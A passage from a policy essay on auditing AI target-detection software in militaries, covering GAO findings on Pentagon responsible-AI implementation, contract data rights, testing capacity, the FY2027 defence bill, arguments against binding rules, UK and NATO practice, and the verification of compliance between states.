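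The Pentagon's own records are a better basis for a general rule. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) drew on more than 1,300 confidential military assessments of reported civilian casualties since 2014. In a 2015 case in Ramadi, observers mistook a child for an "unknown heavy object" that a man was dragging. Officials admitted that they had not analysed the assessments together to find patterns. If officials sorted the assessments by cause, they could estimate how often an old record, a misread image or a rushed decision caused the error, and so which of the three requirements would have helped most often.

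## Whether armed forces carry the requirements out

Several people have to act before an operator can learn where a detector fails. Officials have to turn the principle that operators should know this into an instruction and name someone responsible for it. A contracting officer has to require the supplier to hand over what testers need, testers have to measure the failures, and the unit has to train its analysts on the results. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the United States, where GAO can question Pentagon staff on behalf of Congress and publish the answers.

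### From principle to instruction

The Department of Defense's 2022 plan for responsible AI contained 64 efforts and named a lead office for each line of work. Military Times, citing GAO's October 2026 review, reports that 29 of them, or 45%, were still incomplete in April 2026, almost four years later. The count gives every effort equal weight, so it doesn't show how much progress has been made on the important ones. For auditors, one of the most useful parts of the plan was a toolkit with standard contract clauses on testing, performance monitoring and data rights. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, a separate study published in April 2026, the toolkit was reportedly still under development in September 2025.

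Some of the delay came from confusion about authority. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that two documents defining the role of CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, were still drafts in June 2024, which left its responsibilities unclear to the rest of the department. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, said at a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon was often unclear about who was responsible for what.

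CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which had three of its ten posts filled, was also supposed to run a working council where the services could compare problems. The council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had difficulties during that period that working together could have eased, and ExecutiveGov mentions inconsistent interpretation of the guidance as one of them. The services therefore had no regular meeting where they could discover, for example, if the Army took "appropriate understanding" to mean a practical test and the Navy took it to mean a slide presentation.

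The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ. That was only eight days after GAO published its review, so the delay is weak evidence of unwillingness. Stronger evidence is that CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a restructuring.

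### What the contract lets a buyer see

A force can audit a model only as far as its contract allows. US procurement rules distinguish several kinds of rights in software and technical data. If the government and a company both pay for the development, the government commonly gets "government purpose rights", which let it use and change the material and share it with other contractors who work for the government, but not sell it. A company that pays for all the development keeps much tighter control, and commercial software usually comes under the seller's own licence. The rules predate today's models, and lawyers can argue over whether a file of weights counts as software, data or something else.

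Rights to a file are also of little use if the buyer never ordered a copy. The table shows how this applies to the launcher detector.

| What the force bought | What an independent auditor could do |
|---|---|
| Use of the detector through the vendor's cloud service | Submit images and count errors, if the licence permits it. The vendor may change the model between tests |
| A copy of the software under a commercial licence | Run and archive one version on government computers, within the terms of the licence |
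| Government purpose rights, but no delivery of weights or data | No more than the force's existing access allows, until the vendor supplies the files |
| Government purpose rights, with weights, training data and test data delivered | Inspect everything, or pass it to a second contractor for an independent check |

GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies, including four acquisitions at the Pentagon, and read 44 contracts and agreements signed between 2018 and 2025. It chose the cases for variety, so the results don't measure how common each problem is. One of the cases was Maven. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted the technology as fast as possible. The officials later found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They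 have since added performance requirements and given several vendors small contracts to test the products before larger purchases.

The agency also held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers to work out which data rights Maven needed, and the officials still wanted more training afterwards. If staff on the Pentagon's best-known AI programme found these clauses difficult after years of practice, a small programme office will probably find them harder.

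Cost can push a buyer towards weaker terms. Proposals for software to improve targeting on the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused and is looking for cheaper arrangements. A vendor will also want payment for giving up its weights and training data, and GAO's study has no figures for the cost of full audit rights.

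Faster kinds of agreement leave more of the terms to negotiators. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, using a procedure that is largely exempt from the normal procurement rules. Such agreements do not always contain the usual protective clauses, so officials have to decide which to add. This flexibility can attract companies that would otherwise refuse government work. But negotiators need to know what an auditor will want years later, and the Pentagon has fewer staff who can advise them. Federal News Network's *5 NDAA proposals that could impact DoD employees* (2026) reports that the department lost nearly 93,000 civilian employees between December 2024 and March 2026, and describes its procurement workforce as shrunken.

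### Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

White House procurement guidance from April 2025 recommends that agencies test AI before and after buying it, on data the vendor cannot access. Such data is close to the sealed test set an auditor of the launcher detector would want. However, the guidance exempts national security systems, which include most targeting software.

A civilian case in GAO's study shows how a contract can prevent testing even when officials want it. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) were buying software to help communities plan for disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so they used an existing one, which did not let them require the vendor to test the product after the award. On another project, FEMA staff found that a model for assessing storm damage had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but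 did not document the problem, so colleagues elsewhere who used the same contract might not have learned of it. The Pentagon's policies don't require staff to record such lessons either, though the department has agreed to change that.

The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for independent testing. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46, arguing that the cuts would remove redundant work. The services still have their own testers, who may know a system better but answer to the organisation that wants it. In 2025 the Pentagon also set out to dismantle its offices for reducing civilian harm, including the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had written into law in 2022. Specialists from these offices could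 have questioned a target's classification, which nobody effectively did at Minab.

For what happens inside individual projects, the main evidence is a survey in GAO's October review. GAO put questions to ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including software that identifies targets or processes surveillance. KJZZ gives these results:

- Most of the officials said their projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI.
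- Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.
- Six had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.

The last result is ambiguous because a team that looks hard for risks will usually find some, so the four projects that reported none may be the more worrying ones. The answers on monitoring are easier to interpret. An official who does not know whether monitoring will happen has probably not arranged it, although some of the projects were at an early stage.

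GAO selected these ten projects from the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even if it had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 12% and 74%. The survey also relied on officials' accounts of their own work. They had reason to make it look good, so their unfavourable answers are more credible than their favourable ones.

The Pentagon needs to know whom to train, but GAO reported in December 2023 that it could not fully identify its AI workforce or say which posts needed AI skills. GAO's recommendation to assign someone that task was still open in October 2026. Units also take their procedures from doctrine, and the military has not published the new targeting doctrine it approved in April 2026. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it requires a target nomination to include a model's version or known failures.

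### What Congress may add

Hegseth's January 2026 "AI-first" memo created a board that can waive any requirement not set in law, which made statutes more important. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 kept a general duty to test but left the details to the agencies. A future secretary could restore stricter policies, but a later one could drop them again.

The annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 is the most likely source of new statutory rules. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme in that version to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme covers AI from development and procurement to operation, as MeriTalk's earlier *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* also reports. The May draft also called for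 a framework to speed up the approval and deployment of AI models.

An incident programme could do for detectors what accident reporting has done for aircraft. If three units separately noticed that a detector mistook timber lorries for launchers, a central office could see the pattern and warn a fourth. But the programme would only collect incidents that somebody recognised and attributed to AI. Officials could well file a strike like the one at Minab as an intelligence failure. Reporting would also begin only after an error, so it could not replace tests.

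Both chambers' bills would strengthen the Pentagon's intellectual property rights. Field (2026) writes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that both would make government purpose rights the default. This could do more for auditability than another statement of principles if the final text covers model weights and training data, but it may do very little if the text covers only the information needed to repair equipment, as the popular label "right to repair" suggests.

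The bill had not become law by mid-November. A Senate vote to open debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed, because Democrats objected to the total spending and the war with Iran. Staff still began reconciling the House bill with the Senate committee's version in September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), dated 17 November, describes enactment as likely but predicts no vote in either chamber before December. Senator Tim Kaine told Defense Daily that he expects Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending, which is harder to agree on. It is unclear whether the Senate committee's version contains the incident programme. If the two chambers do not agree before the new Congress begins in January, the bill expires and they have to start again.

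A separate bipartisan Senate bill concerns commercial models already in use. It would direct the defense secretary to set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors and issue voluntary guidance for them, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The Center for American Progress goes further, asking legislators to use the fiscal 2027 bill to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

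Congress can also investigate without new legislation. Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracts from January. But President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information and to work with the White House on those requests, according to a news summary in Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. A committee that wanted Maven's test results from a vendor might therefore have to negotiate with the administration it was investigating. The public has even less information. Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their uses of AI, but the Pentagon is exempt, and GAO chose its military cases from a classified list of more than 200 activities.

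### The case against binding requirements

Opponents of binding rules have a serious argument, much of it about delay. In a war the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys within weeks. If certification takes two months, a force will always be using a detector whose training is two months out of date. Hegseth said in a January speech that the Pentagon's committee cycles of months and years were unacceptable, and few people who have dealt with military procurement would defend them.

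Delay can also kill people. Suppose a detector would let a force destroy 30 missile launchers a week sooner, and missiles from each launcher would kill two people in that week. Delaying the detector's use by a week for an audit would then lead to 60 deaths. Those deaths are easy to overlook because nobody holds an inquiry into a launcher that a force might have found sooner. Officials who answer only for visible mistakes will therefore tend to demand too many checks.

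Rivals may not impose such limits on themselves. China has not endorsed the Political Declaration on military AI. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not. An authoritarian rival can also sign a rule and ignore it in secret, whereas a democracy that puts the same rule in statute can expect its courts, legislators and press to enforce it.

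Finally, detailed rules become outdated as technology changes. A law written in 2018 for image detectors would probably have required tests of how accurately they draw boxes around objects, and included nothing useful about language models that summarise intelligence. A contractor would then spend money meeting the old requirement while nobody examined the new risk. Repealing a bad statute takes far longer than correcting a policy memo, which is a good reason to prefer policy while the technology changes this fast.

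### How well these arguments hold up

Many supporters of testing reply that tested and understood systems work better in combat. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. That goes too far, since publishing a training set may help an enemy and do nothing for the force. His claim is much more plausible for tests and operator training. Maven's detectors were useless for assessing damage in Ukraine until developers retrained them, and a commander would have lost nothing by knowing this in advance.

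An older case strongly supports the reply. Before the Second World War the US Navy rarely fired its Mark 14 torpedo with a live warhead, partly to save money, and it kept the torpedo's magnetic exploder so secret that crews knew little about it. In combat the torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep, and many failed to explode. Officials blamed the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire some through a fishing net off Australia, and the holes showed how deep they ran. The Navy did not correct the last major fault until late 1943. A few days of realistic tests before the war would have helped a great deal, and secrecy made the faults harder for crews to find.

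Some forces have done well with little formal testing. Ukrainian engineers have changed drones every few weeks on soldiers' advice, and by most accounts this has worked better than long trials would have. It works because a pilot immediately sees a drone miss, whereas analysts often get no such feedback when software nominates the wrong target. Mandatory testing before use is therefore easier to justify for target-nomination software than for a drone's navigation software.

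GAO's evidence also weakens the claim that testing makes procurement slow. Officials who complained of delay blamed the contract process and a lack of experts. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that a contract can take two years to award because of market research and an approval process that may last a year. A force could cut much of that time without shortening a two-week test. Some tests add no delay, because staff can run them in peacetime or while the force uses a detector only to direct drones. Still, nobody has published a measurement of how long audits delay military AI, so opponents may be right about particular programmes.

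Calculating the lives saved and lost also requires the detector's error rate. If the untested detector would have sent bombs to 40 lorries in that first week, each with two people inside, an audit that prevented those strikes would save 80 lives but lead to 60 other deaths. With ten such lorries, it would save only 20 lives. Nobody can tell which case applies without testing the detector. The published figures on US operations in Iran are counts of targets, so neither side can use them to show how many lives faster targeting saved or took.

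The conduct of rivals matters more for some requirements than for others. Publishing training data may give an advantage to an enemy that does not publish its own, but a force benefits from measuring its own detector's errors whatever the enemy does. Chinese officers seem to worry about unreliable systems too. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study of Chinese-language defence journals, Sam Bresnick found many authors worried about poor data, inadequate testing and systems they could not trust. Journal articles don't prove that the Chinese military tests its systems well, but they make it less likely that the military regards testing as a Western handicap.

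The argument that rules become obsolete is the most persuasive of the four, and it mainly concerns how legislators write the rules. A statute that required a calibration error below 0.05 would soon be out of date. Legislators could instead require the force to measure errors on data the vendor had never seen and to give the results to whoever relies on the output. That rule would have suited the detectors of 2018 and the language models of 2026 equally well. There would still be disputes about what to measure. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist.

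A statute could also allow emergency waivers. For instance, a named senior official could approve an untested model for 30 days, with written reasons sent to the armed services committees. The force could still act quickly when it needed to, and the official would be accountable for the decision. But a busy headquarters may renew such waivers automatically, so the law would need to limit renewals or require testing to begin when the waiver does.

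### Britain and NATO

Under its 2024 directive on dependable AI, the British Ministry of Defence gives responsibility to named Responsible AI Senior Officers in its main organisations. They also report publicly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), published in October, covers progress since 2024 and the move from policy to practice. A named officer is harder to overlook than a council without a charter, and the Pentagon could easily do the same. But the officers belong to the organisation they report on. The National Audit Office, which examines British government spending for Parliament, could check their account much as GAO checked the Pentagon's. Until an outside body does so, it is hard to tell whether British practice is better than American practice or just less closely examined.

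NATO has more difficulty, because its members have to agree on standards and it buys relatively little itself. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work in February 2023 on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it aimed to finish by the end of that year. NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 still described an alliance-wide system for testing and evaluating AI as something to build. By contrast, NATO bought the Maven Smart System in March 2025, only six months after outlining its requirement. This speed does not prove that anyone skipped the tests, but NATO's auditors can inspect only what the contract with Palantir allows, and NATO has not published that contract.

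In all three cases, officials adopted principles first and later worked out how to check compliance. The American record looks the worst partly because GAO examined it.

### Could states verify each other's compliance?

If rivals could check each other's targeting software, the competition argument would be much weaker. Arms control treaties have allowed such checks for some weapons. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year and use satellites to count silos and submarines between visits.

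Software is much harder to inspect. A computer running a well-tested launcher detector looks the same as one running an untested detector. Suppose one headquarters in ten used a prohibited version, and inspectors visited 18 at random. If the software stayed in place, they would have an 85% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But staff could replace it in minutes, before inspectors reached the computer. Chips that record which programs a computer has run could make the swap harder to conceal, but the inspecting state would have to trust the chips, and the host could hide other computers.

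An inspection thorough enough to detect cheating might also reveal too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off prevents many agreements both sides would otherwise want. The trade-off is severe for a detector, because a rival could use the tests to find disguises that fool it. Inspectors could use images chosen by a neutral party and receive only a pass or fail, but the inspected state would have to trust whoever chose the images, and the rival would have to trust that the state had submitted the model it really uses.

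A rival would have different evidence for checking each of the three requirements. Anyone can see whether a state has published a dataset, but not whether it trained its detector on that dataset. A state could show that it has auditors and publish summaries of their findings, but a rival might reasonably suspect that the summaries are selective. Outsiders have practically no way to see how well operators understand confidence scores. They can often see that a strike hit the wrong building, as at Minab, but they cannot tell from video of a missile whether the mistake came from a model, a database or a person.

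The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no verification system, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. A treaty on audits of targeting software could fail in the same way. Complying while others cheated would still be less dangerous than under the 1972 convention, because a state would not disarm itself by continuing to test its own detectors.

Allies have better prospects of checking each other's systems because they already share secrets, hold joint exercises and want those systems to work. NATO members could run their detectors on a common set of sealed images and exchange the error rates, or lend each other security-cleared auditors. An ally might refuse because its detector was bad, or because it had promised a vendor or a third country to keep the details secret. In either case, its partners could decline to strike targets nominated by its software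 until a person had checked them against another source.
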